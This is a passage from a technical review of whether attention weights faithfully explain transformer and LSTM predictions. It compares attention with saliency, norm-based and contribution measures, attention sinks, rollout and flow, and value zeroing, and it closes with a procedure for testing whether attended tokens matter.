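| Simple model, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Simple model, alternative weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

On all four datasets, the simple model performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. On IMDb, it performed as well as the full LSTM. So the LSTM's attention weights contain information about which words are useful for the task.

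However, the test shows only that the highlighted words are informative to a second model. It doesn't establish faithfulness, meaning that the first model relied on those words, because the LSTM may have drawn the same information from other positions.

#### Training a model to use different weights

The alternative weights in the last row of the table come from models that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to imitate the original LSTM's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, the training minimized

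$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the new model, $b$ is the original, and TVD (total variation distance) is the change in predicted probability when there are two classes. A larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the new model to attend elsewhere.

This worked on all four datasets. On IMDb, the new model's F1 score was 0.906, its predictions differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, and its weights had a JSD of 0.405 from the original weights. For a model trained only to imitate the predictions, with $\lambda = 0$, the difference in predictions was 0.011 and the JSD was 0.043. Moving a large part of the attention to other words therefore barely reduced accuracy. On SST, the JSD could rise almost to the maximum without making the predictions noticeably less similar.

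The trained alternatives were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found text by text, or matched the original predictions less closely. In that sense, the earlier experiment made attention weights seem easier to change than they are. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, summarize Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply as showing that training seldom produces such weights, even when that is the goal. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results do not support this stronger claim, and they state that their findings should give pause to anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation.

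"Attention is not not Explanation" puts more stress on the diagnostic test, in which the alternative weights usually did badly. On SST and IMDb, the simple model did worse with these weights than with equal ones. On Diabetes, the alternative model's own predictions were already worse than the original's, with a score of 0.690, so the failure of its weights in the diagnostic test means less.

The failures on SST and IMDb can also support the opposite conclusion, that the attention weights of the models that produced the alternative weights were a poor guide to which words those models used. These models still classified reviews about as well as the original. If their highest weights were on words of little use, the models must have obtained the useful information some other way, probably from the recurrent encoder, which had already copied it to other positions.

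### Which findings hold up

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the evidence for the weak correlations convincing. How much these correlations prove depends on how reliable gradients and leave-one-out are, and both are imperfect measures. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the dispute, describes a later comparison in which several explanation methods, including attention, agreed with one another only slightly. The comparison's conclusion was that disagreement with other methods should not count against a method.

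Shuffling the weights and searching for alternative weights on single texts show little about faithfulness. The results mostly reflect how many sets of weights can produce the same weighted vote. However, Wiegreffe and Pinter also found alternatives under their own stricter conditions, so alternatives do exist.

The implications of the trained alternatives depend on an assumption, stated by Jacovi and Goldberg, that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. If this is true, two different sets of weights cannot both be faithful. But two models could also reach the same predictions through different reasoning, with each model's attention weights correctly describing its own reasoning. The experiments cannot rule this out. They show at most that a model's predictions do not determine its attention weights.

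Serrano and Smith's results are the hardest to dismiss. Like Jain and Wallace, they changed a trained model's attention weights, but only to measure what each item contributed, not to offer the changed weights as a rival explanation. If attention explains a model's output, removing the items with the highest weights should affect that output most, but they often used gradients to find smaller sets of items whose removal had a larger effect.

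Training can also make attention weights actively misleading, so that a model relies on words to which it gives almost no attention.

The kind of task also makes a difference. According to Bibal and colleagues, research on several tasks found that learned attention matters little when a model classifies a single text. It matters much more in translation and in tasks that compare two texts, where changing the weights seriously harms performance and attention agreed better with measures of importance.

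Jain and Wallace's results suggest that a model can depend heavily on its attention layer even when the weights are a poor ranking of the words' importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the weights had a large effect on the model's answers to questions about CNN news articles, so attention clearly mattered there. Yet for these questions, the weights had some of the lowest correlations in the study with other measures of importance, 0.20 with gradients and 0.16 with leave-one-out.

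### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone would use attention to find out which words matter when saliency methods exist for that purpose. Saliency methods score each input word by its effect on the output, tracing the whole computation from the input words to the prediction. An attention weight describes only one step of that computation, and the vectors at that step may already contain information from other words.

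The simplest saliency method takes the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to the word's vector $x_i$. Bastings and Filippova recommend distinguishing this, which measures sensitivity, from the gradient multiplied by the input:

$$\text{sensitivity: } \big\|\nabla_{x_i} f\big\| \qquad\qquad \text{saliency: } \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$$

If $f = 3x_1 + 5x_2$, with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0$, the gradients are 3 and 5, so the output is more sensitive to $x_2$. But multiplying each gradient by its input gives 6 and 0, which shows that $x_2$ contributed nothing to this output. A single gradient can be close to zero when a model is very confident, so a method called integrated gradients averages the gradient over many steps from a neutral input to the real one.

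The usual defence of attention is convenience. Attention weights need one run of the model, but a gradient adds only a backward pass and about one line of code. Leave-one-out needs 501 runs for a text of 500 tokens. Bastings and Filippova also note the irony of judging attention by how well it agrees with gradients when one could simply use the gradients.

This argument is convincing for a developer who wants to rank the input words by importance, but it is weaker as a recommendation of any particular method. On DeYoung and colleagues' film-review data, gradients scored only slightly better than attention on comprehensiveness (0.142 to 0.129), and attention did slightly better on sufficiency. Bastings and Filippova endorse no single method, and they warn that a list of word scores is an explanation only in a narrow sense, because it omits how the words combine. They do not object to studying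 attention for other purposes, such as finding out what individual heads do.

Bibal and colleagues answer that models learn attention anyway, so it would be useful if the same weights could also explain predictions. They add that the dispute has led to new methods for making attention more faithful. Both points are reasons to keep working on attention, but neither is evidence that today's weights rank tokens by importance better than saliency scores do.

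### Words that count against the prediction

Attention weights are never negative, so a word that pushes the model away from its answer can get a high weight and look like a reason for that answer. For example, if a restaurant review praises the "good service" and calls the food "horrible garbage", both phrases may get high weights, but only "horrible garbage" supports a negative label.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. For each input, they removed the token or image region with the largest score and checked whether the model became less confident in its prediction. The explanation failed if the score was positive but the removal made the model more confident. They removed tokens in three ways (deleting them, setting their attention weights to zero, or replacing them with a blank)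 and averaged the results.

| Score for each token | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

The entries are failure rates. Guessing the direction of a token's effect at random would fail about half the time. Raw attention does better, but it is wrong about the direction in more than a quarter of cases.

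The last two rows show that attention fails partly because its weights have no sign and partly because it often picks a token with little effect in either direction. Multiplying the weights by only the size of the gradient leaves every score positive, so it cannot identify opposing words. It still cut the failure rate on Yelp from 31% to 15%, presumably because it changed which token ranked highest.

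The success of attention × gradient is partly a result of how the test works. If $\alpha_i$ is the weight on token $i$, the effect of setting that weight to zero is approximately

$$f(\alpha_i) - f(0) \approx \alpha_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_i}$$

The right-hand side is the attention × gradient score. Zeroing the weight was one of the three removal methods, so the score estimates part of what the test measures. An explanation should show the effect of removal, so this overlap doesn't make the method wrong, but the 94–98% success rate may not carry over to other tests of importance.

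Measures that remove many tokens at once can miss this problem. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, explanations that passed the test had about the same sufficiency scores as ones that failed it. The researchers think the lower-ranked tokens, most of which did support the prediction, hid the error at the top of the ranking.

### What carries over to transformers

The recurrent classifiers of 2019 had one attention weight per word, or two in the models that also attended to sentences, and the last attention layer came directly before the prediction. In a transformer, each head in each layer has a full matrix of weights, and later layers process the results. Serrano and Smith warned that such models might behave differently. Three years later, Bibal and colleagues found only a few studies in the debate that dealt with several heads at once.

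The finding that attention can be unnecessary carries over least to transformers. An LSTM moves information between words without attention, so it can classify text well even when every word gets equal weight. A transformer can move information between words only through attention, although it too can do some simple tasks with fixed attention weights.

Alternative weights can also exist in a transformer, but they are more constrained because each head outputs a vector rather than a single vote. If value vectors have 64 entries, the new weights must satisfy 64 conditions to keep the output the same, plus one more to sum to 1. For a query that can attend to 512 tokens, this leaves at least 447 independent ways to change the weights without affecting the head's output. With fewer than 65 tokens, there may be none. Bibal and colleagues describe work that uses this freedom to split a head's weights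 into a part that affects the output, called effective attention, and a part that does not. They consider effective attention a promising basis for explanations.

The problem of mixed vectors carries over most directly to transformers, because their layers also mix information between words. The less of the original word each vector retains, the worse the problem is. Tutek and Šnajder argue that nothing in the training of a recurrent classifier rewards preserving individual words, since it is trained only to get the label right. Two of their remedies are to add each word's original vector back to the encoder's output, and to train the model to fill in hidden words as well as to classify. BERT in effect has both, because transformers add each layer's output to the vector already there, and BERT was trained to fill in hidden words. This is a reason to expect a closer link between vectors and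 words than in a plain LSTM, although a dozen or more layers of mixing weaken that link.

Liu and colleagues provide some direct evidence from two transformers that answer questions about images, using the weights from the last attention layer. In one of these models, raw attention got the direction wrong in about 40% of cases on one set of questions. Attention × gradient also did worse in the transformers than in the simpler models. When they added layers to the simpler models, failure rates rose for almost every method they tested, which suggests that depth itself makes explanations less reliable.

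*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes a language model that was told not to use a certain word and sometimes used it anyway. In the cases with the strongest pull toward the forbidden word, "do not" got an average attention weight of 0.006 in both failures and successes, though one might expect a lower weight in failures if attention showed what the model relied on. The forbidden word in the instruction got 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. These are averages over all heads and layers, so a single head could still have behaved differently when the model failed.

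The theoretical paper *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate neither proved nor disproved that attention can explain predictions. Bibal and colleagues attribute much of the deadlock to how the studies were done. In most studies, researchers tested one or two tasks of their own choosing, with different models and definitions of an explanation, and the field still had no agreed way to measure faithfulness.

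## Why a large attention weight can have little effect

Most of the 2019 experiments measured how far attention weights differ from importance but did not identify why. In a transformer, researchers can trace a weight from one head towards the model's output to see where it loses its effect. The value vector it multiplies may be very small, or may point against the rest of the output. A different set of weights may produce the same output. The attended position may hold mostly information from elsewhere in the text, and the rest of the layer may outweigh or cancel what the head adds. Researchers can correct for each of these problems, but not for all of them with a single method.

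### The size of value vectors

A head adds up value vectors multiplied by attention weights, and the layer multiplies the sum by a learned matrix. Because matrix multiplication is linear, multiplying each value vector first gives the same result. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output in this form:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\tilde v_j, \qquad \tilde v_j = v_j W_O$$

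Here $W_O$ is the head's own part of the matrix. Each token's score is the length (norm) of its term in the sum, $\alpha_{ij}\|\tilde v_j\|$. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 scores 0.09, less than the 0.2 for a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, using Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia passages. In an average head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

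For separators, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69. Heads that gave the separator a large weight tended to have a short vector for it, so separators added little to the output despite their weights. This supports Clark and colleagues' idea that attending to the separator is a way of doing nothing. The correlation was weaker for the start marker (−0.34) and for commas and full stops (−0.25). It was close to zero for all other tokens (−0.06), so for ordinary words vector length adds variation but does not systematically offset the weight.

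Rarer words also had longer vectors in BERT. Averaged over all heads, the rank correlation between frequency rank and vector length was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. Common words thus contribute less mainly because their vectors are shorter, and a table of average weights by word type doesn't show most of this difference. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 for length and 0.28 for weight.

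Kobayashi and colleagues also used attention in a German-to-English translation model to match each English word to its German source. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% when they chose the source word with the highest weight and 25.0% when they chose the one with the highest norm-based score. Two older word-matching programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Finding the best layer normally requires knowing the correct matches, but here the layer with the largest norms was also the best, so it could be found without them. This did not hold when they matched source words to the word the model was about to produce, instead of the one it had just read. In that case, the layer with the largest norms had an error rate of 83%.

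The correction takes little compute because each token has only one vector length per head. Before adding the attention matrix to the running sum, a program multiplies each column by the vector length of that column's token. The rows no longer sum to 1 afterwards.

### The direction of value vectors

Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel each other, and lengths alone cannot reveal this. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each term points along the output:

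$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\;\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\;\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

The three factors on the right are the attention weight, the relative size of the vector and its direction. A token reinforces the output if its value is positive and opposes it if its value is negative. The values for one query position sum to 1 because the terms $\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j$ add up to $o_i$.

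Suppose a head's value vectors have a single entry, −0.1 for one token and 1 for another, and the head gives these tokens attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, respectively. The output is −0.08 + 0.20 = 0.12.

| | Token A | Token B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Weight × value | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Share of the lengths | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Contribution weight | −0.67 | 1.67 | 1 |

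Token A has four times the attention weight of token B, but the output is positive only because of B. The norm-based measure ranks B first but gives A a positive share, as if A also helped make the output positive.

A contribution weight can also be 0 for a token that affects the output. If the two terms of a sum are (0, 1) and (1, −1), the output is (1, 0). The first term is at right angles to the output, so its contribution is 0. Without it, though, the output would be (1, −1), which points in a different direction. The norm-based score is the length of that change. It is therefore the better measure of how much a head's output would change without a token if the other weights stayed the same, while the contribution weight measures the token's share of the actual output.

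They are also hard to average because they become enormous when the output is close to zero. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in the example, the output would be 0.01 and the contributions −9 and 10. Averaging B's contribution over the two cases gives 5.8, mostly because of a position where the head's output was almost zero. Summing the numerators and denominators separately and then dividing is safer, and gives 1.72.

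#### What attention weights leave out

Cunningham and Cirone computed contribution weights for Llama-3.1-8B, measuring each token against the combined output of all heads in the layer. They tested how much of the variance each factor explains, alone or multiplied by another. The table shows their results ($R^2$) on web text.

| Factors | All tokens | First token only | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
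| Attention weight | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Weight × size | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight × direction | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Size × direction | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

Attention weights alone explain 5.5% of the variance over all tokens and 44.9% without the first token. Adding direction raises the 44.9% to 83.4%. Over all tokens, adding size helps more than adding direction, presumably because the first token gets large weights but has a very short value vector. The figures were almost the same on a set of school mathematics problems.

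If contribution is the right quantity to measure, the table shows how much a researcher misses by looking only at attention weights. The percentages are not evidence that it is the right quantity, because contribution weights are defined as the product of the three factors, so all three together would explain 100%.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received an average of 70.8% of the attention but contributed 14.2% of the output. The paper lists the same figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 63.2% and 24.3%.

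Among tokens other than the first, contributions were more concentrated than attention. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the entropy over these tokens was 2.61 for attention and 2.27 for the absolute contributions, equivalent to even splits over about 14 and 10 tokens. Some tokens that receive moderate weights therefore add little in the direction of the output.

#### Removing the top tokens

The better evidence for contribution weights comes from removing tokens. Cunningham and Cirone compared attention weights, two norm-based scores and absolute contribution weights in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each score, they ranked the tokens in each head by the average score they received from their own and later positions. They then set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and measured the change in perplexity. These two tests are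 versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

On the mathematics problems, contribution weights did best in all four models at every removal rate. Removing the tokens they ranked highest did the most damage, and removing those they ranked lowest did the least. Attention weights generally did worst. Taking norms into account improved on attention weights, and taking direction into account brought the largest further gain. The order was similar on web text.

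However, Cunningham and Cirone excluded sinks from the tokens they removed in these tests. When they allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once. Under the usual reading of comprehensiveness, this collapse counts in favor of ranking by attention, but Cunningham and Cirone count it against attention because sinks carry no meaning. Yet if importance means how much the output changes when a token is removed, sinks are important. The tests therefore support using contribution weights to rank ordinary words, but not to rank every token.

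### Do sinks absorb attention or suppress information?

Everyone in this dispute agrees that sinks have small value vectors. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured them in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and found that the sink's value vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as other tokens' value vectors in the same head. The dispute is about whether these short vectors still have a function.

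On the passive view, an attention sink absorbs weight and has no other effect. If a head puts all its weight on one token, its output is that token's value vector, so the head can output exactly zero only if that vector is zero. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves this and a version for heads that put nearly all their weight on the sink. Fu and colleagues set the first token's value vector to zero in heads where that token received more than 75% of the attention. They expected this to have little effect if the vector only absorbs attention, and they report that the results confirmed this.

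Cunningham and Cirone argue instead that sinks actively suppress information. They found that the sink's value vector points slightly against those of other tokens (cosine similarity of about −0.2), while the other tokens' value vectors point slightly in the same direction as one another (about 0.2). Mudarisov and colleagues also found negative similarities for the sink, from −0.1 to −0.2, in all five models. On this account, many small weights on ordinary words would together push the head's output in a shared direction, and the sink cancels that push.

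One of their arguments concerns the length of a head's output. Let $a$ be the weight on the sink, $s$ the length of its value vector, $\kappa$ the length of the other tokens' weighted average and $\gamma$ the dot product of the two vectors. Then

$$\|o\|^2 = a^2 s^2 + 2a(1-a)\gamma + (1-a)^2\kappa^2$$

If the sink only absorbed unneeded attention, the output vector should be shortest when the sink gets all the weight. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was instead shortest when the sink's weight was well below 1.

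An output that is shortest at a sink weight below 1 is weak evidence that the sink's vector opposes the others, because the formula gives this result for any small sink vector that doesn't point well towards them. With $\kappa = 1$, $s = 0.2$ and a cosine of −0.2, the output is shortest at a sink weight of 0.93, where its length is 0.185, barely below the 0.2 at full weight. If the sink's vector were at right angles to the others, the minimum would still come at 0.96.

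They also shrank the sink's value vector step by step to zero in layers 2 to 30, and perplexity rose steadily. This is better evidence, since a vector with no function could shrink without harm, but it does not show what the function is. Yoo and colleagues describe the sink's value as a shared bias, because a head that attends to the sink at almost every position adds nearly the same small vector at each of them. The rest of the model was trained with that vector present, so removing it could do harm even if it cancelled nothing.

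In one experiment, Yoo and colleagues set the largest entry of the sink's key to zero. The sink disappeared, and accuracy on one benchmark fell from 65.8% to 61.3%. They conclude that the sink's key carries useful information. The same drop would be expected under the passive view, because the freed weight has to go to other tokens, whose value vectors then add unwanted information. In another experiment, they turned other positions' head outputs towards the sink's value vector, which raised three accuracy scores by 0.3 to 0.7 points. This is more direct evidence that the vector's direction is useful, but the effect is small.

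Part of the disagreement may come from treating all sinks alike. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) cites work that distinguishes sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast information. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from the largest average attention any token received in each head. The classifier seemed to rely mainly on sinks with large value vectors, and many of the lower-ranked sinks were tokens in the model's own answer, not the start token. Binkowski and colleagues note that this association does not prove a causal role.

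The dispute makes little difference to reading an average attention matrix, because on either view a weight of 0.7 on the first token greatly overstates how much that token contributes to the head's output.

### Different weights with the same output

Different attention weights can give the same head output, as in the recurrent models of 2019. For example, if the values are 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give an output of 2.

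*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that such alternatives generally exist whenever a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have dimensions. The proof counts conditions as in the earlier 512-token example, but it must also ensure that none of the new weights is negative. Softmax gives every visible token a weight above zero, so the weights stay positive after a small enough change in any direction that preserves both the output and their sum. In the three-token example, the direction is (1, −2, 1). Starting from the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), adding 0.3 times this direction gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), and subtracting 0.2 times it gives (0, 1, 0). The weights can change much less when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token.

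#### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues propose a correction called effective attention, which is the part of the weights that affects the output. They compute it by projecting each row of weights onto the space in which changes affect the output. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which also gives an output of 2.

The example also shows a weakness of effective attention, which gives the third token the largest share even when that token's actual weight is 0. Effective attention weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. They are the part of the attention weights that the head's output determines, and this part doesn't necessarily show which tokens the head used.

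Brunner and colleagues compared effective attention with ordinary attention in BERT, whose value vectors have 64 entries. The two were identical in texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as texts grew longer. When effective attention was averaged over the Wikipedia passages, the separator no longer had a large share in the middle layers. This agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding. However, their norm-based measure works at any length, while effective attention does not change the separator's weight in a short text.

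#### Could the head produce the other weights?

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that alternative weights should count only if the head can produce them from its own queries and keys. Wiegreffe and Pinter had a similar objection to the weights that Jain and Wallace picked separately for each text. If the keys are fixed and have 64 entries, changing the query gives at most 64 independent ways to change the scores, however long the text is. Keeping a 64-entry output the same imposes 64 conditions, so there may be no small change to the weights that meets them all.

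A researcher can read the weights a head used directly but, given the proof, cannot assume that the output depended on those particular weights. A study can avoid this problem by using texts with no more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, limited their examples to 64 tokens for this reason.

### Positions that hold information from many tokens

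An attention weight connects two positions, and from the second layer on, each position's vector already contains information from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT. They used gradients to calculate how strongly each position's vector responds to small changes in every input token, then converted the results into shares. The position's own token had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

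The original token can still usually be identified. In the last layer, the position's own token had the largest share of any token in about 70% of cases. A simple linear transformation, followed by a search for the most similar input token in the same text, identified the original token 93% of the time. A position can therefore keep a recognisable trace of its own token even when most of the influence on it comes from other tokens. Attention to that position may draw on its own token or on the others.

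Pascual and colleagues used the same gradient method to measure how much each vector entering a layer contributed to a head's output, and how much each original input token did. They compared both sets of shares with the head's attention weights. The weights matched the vectors' shares very well, with an average correlation above 0.85 in 90% of heads. The match with the input tokens' shares weakened with depth, and the median correlation was below 0.25 in the last four layers. Attention weights therefore show accurately how a head uses its input vectors, but they are a poor guide to which words it draws on.

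Averages by distance have the same problem. In BERT's early layers, heads attended mostly to earlier positions, and in its later layers mostly to later ones. When Pascual and colleagues traced the outputs to the input tokens, the pattern after layer 4 was much more even, because the later positions already contained information from words before them. They also found that separators in the middle layers had collected general information about the text, so some heads that seem to attend only to separators may be drawing on that information. This suggests that separators aren't purely passive, although their short vectors limit how much each head takes from them.

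### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, offer two ways to trace attention back to the input using only the weights. Both begin by allowing for the residual connection, the step in which a layer adds its output to the vector already at the position. They average each layer's attention over its heads and mix it in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$, in which every position attends only to itself:

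$$\hat A = 0.5\,A + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices together, from the last layer down to the first. Take the text "dogs chase cats" and a model with two layers. In layer 1, "chase" attends only to "dogs". In layer 2, "cats" attends only to "chase". In all other cases, positions attend to themselves. Half of each row now goes to the position itself, so the row for "chase" in layer 1 is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the row for "cats" in layer 2 is (0, 0.5, 0.5). For "cats", rollout gives

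$$0.5 \times (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0) \;+\; 0.5 \times (0,\ 0,\ 1) \;=\; (0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.5)$$

The attention weight from "cats" to "dogs" is zero in both layers, but a quarter of the rollout for "cats" goes to "dogs" because information from "dogs" reaches "cats" through "chase".

Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. For each input token, it calculates the maximum flow between the final position and that token. The route from "cats" to "dogs" has two pipes, each with a capacity of 0.5, so the flow is 0.5. The flows to "chase" and to "cats" itself are also 0.5. Rollout multiplies the weights along a path, but flow is limited only by the narrowest pipe. Flow therefore tends to spread its scores over several tokens, and the scores don't have to sum to 1.

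To study one head, Abnar and Zuidema multiply that head's matrix by the rollout of all the layers below it. For a corpus average, this multiplication has to happen within each text before averaging, because the order can change the result. For example, if two weights along a path are both 1 in half of the texts and both 0 in the rest, the average of their product is 0.5, but the product of their averages is 0.25.

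#### How well they work

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a blank, recorded the drop in the probability of the right answer, and compared these drops with attention from the position that feeds the classifier. In the last layer, the drops had a rank correlation of 0.29 with ordinary attention, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow.

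However, ordinary attention in the first layer already reached 0.69, so using that layer would have worked about as well. The methods also did much worse on a pretrained model that classified film reviews. In its last layer, their correlations with gradients were 0.13 and 0.14, compared with 0.09 for ordinary attention.

Rollout and flow both ignore value vectors and feed-forward networks, and the equal split between attention and the residual connection is an assumption. Flow is also slow. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the text can make it take 16 times as long. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for this reason. That paper's own method combines gradients with relevance scores traced back through the network. Its results therefore depend on which answer is being explained,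 while rollout gives the same scores for every answer.

In models with a causal mask, rollout has a more basic defect. The first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it in one layer stays there in all later ones. In a two-token text where the second token attends equally to both, the second token's row is (0.25, 0.75) in every layer once the residual connection is included. After 12 layers, rollout leaves $0.75^{12} \approx 0.03$ on the second token and gives 0.97 to the first, although the attention weights don't favour it. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a mask, and they recommend correcting for the number of visible tokens before applying their methods to models with one.

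Attention sinks make this worse. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) plots rollout for two texts in six models, including BERT, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Most of the weight fell on a few unimportant tokens, and the plots for the two texts were hard to tell apart. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that rollout may give unclear results in deep models with long contexts.

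### The rest of the layer

A head's output only partly determines a position's next vector. The residual connection adds the old vector, which may be far longer than the head's output. Other heads add their own outputs. Normalization steps rescale the vectors, and the feed-forward network can amplify a small change or shrink a large one.

Other heads can completely cancel a head's output. Suppose one head adds 1 at a position, all of it from "dogs", and another adds −0.9, all of it from "cats". Each token has a contribution weight of 1 within its own head, but the contributions are 10 and −9 relative to the layer's total of 0.1. Measuring against all heads together, as Cunningham and Cirone did, shows the cancellation but leaves out the residual connection and the feed-forward network.

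#### Value zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduces value zeroing, which takes in the whole layer. To measure how much position $i$ depends on position $j$, the method works as follows:

1. Run the layer as usual and record its final output at position $i$.
2. Set the value vector of $j$ to zero in every head, leaving all queries, keys and attention weights as they were.
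3. Run the rest of the layer, including the residual connection, normalization and feed-forward network, and record the new output at $i$.
4. Take 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two outputs.

If the outputs are (3, 4) and (4, 3), their cosine similarity is 0.96, so the score is 0.04. Deleting the token from the layer's input would also change the attention weights, because softmax would redistribute the token's weight among the other tokens. Value zeroing removes only the information that the token supplies. It requires one extra run of the layer for each token.

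The paper tested the method on sentences where a single word determines the grammar, such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", with the verb "do" hidden. The model has to use "pictures" to choose the plural form. BERT picked the right form 96% of the time, so it must have been using such words. Yet raw attention from the hidden verb was worse than random scores at identifying them. The norm-based measure did much better, and value zeroing did best.

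A second test used rollout to combine each method's scores across layers, then compared them with the effect of blanking out each word in the input. The table shows rank correlations for BERT as released and after further training on the task.

| Score | Original BERT | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norm-based | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norm-based, with residual connection and first normalization | −0.08 | −0.17 |
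| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The attention row is for ordinary rollout. Its correlation was 0.71 in Abnar and Zuidema's small model but −0.10 in BERT, on similar tasks. Value zeroing is the best of these methods, but its correlation of 0.31 is still modest. Some of this weakness may come from rollout, which value zeroing also needs here because it covers only one layer at a time.

Including more of the layer in a measure does not always improve it. When the norm-based measure included the residual connection and the first normalization step, its correlation turned negative. The paper's explanation is that the old vector at a position is so long that it dominates the measure and makes the layer seem to mix very little. But that vector already contains information from other words, added in earlier layers. Value zeroing keeps the residual connection and measures only what changes when a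 token's value is set to zero.

Two other methods that cover more of the layer had mixed results. GlobEnc, which *FrugalPrompt* (2025) uses to decide which words of a prompt to keep, adjusts the norms for the residual connections and both normalization steps. Its correlations with the blanking scores were −0.01 and −0.09. ALTI, which uses the distance between each token's vector and the attention block's output, had correlations of 0.17 and 0.19. Cunningham and Cirone object that distance does not show whether a token reinforces or opposes the output.

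Those results come from bidirectional models, but *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) has since applied value zeroing to GPT-2. The published method zeroes a token's value in all heads at once, so it describes a layer. To score one head, a researcher can zero the value in that head only and then average the scores over a corpus, as with attention weights. A head's score may be low because another head supplies the same information, even if the model would fail without both. A high score doesn't guarantee importance either, because later layers may not use the change.

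## Testing whether attended tokens matter to the output

The measures in the last section stop at the output of a head or layer. To find out whether the model's answer depends on a word, a researcher has to change something and run the model through to its answer.

A claim such as "this head's most attended words drive the output" needs evidence that the output depends on those words and that their information reaches the output through this head. Even when a head attends to the name that an answer depends on, removing the head may not change the answer, because other heads can carry the same name to the same position.

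### The procedure

```
for each test text:
    T    = words the head attends to most from the answer position, without sinks
    base = log-probability of the original answer
    for each word set W in {T, 20 random sets, 20 matched sets}:
        a[W] = base - log-probability after replacing W in the text
        b[W] = base - log-probability after blocking attention to W in every head
        c[W] = base - log-probability after blocking attention to W in this head only
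    d = base - log-probability after removing the head
report a, b and c for T minus their averages over the control sets,
with a bootstrap over documents
```

If replacing the words makes the output worse but blocking this head's attention to them does not, the words matter, and the head is at most one of several ways their information reaches the output. The head matters for some other reason if removing it makes the output worse but blocking its attention to the words does not. The test texts should be different from the ones used to choose the head.

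The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens, each computed with the original earlier tokens in place. *Map the Flow*, a 2025 paper on video models, instead reports the relative change in probability:

$$\frac{p_{\text{blocked}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}} \times 100$$

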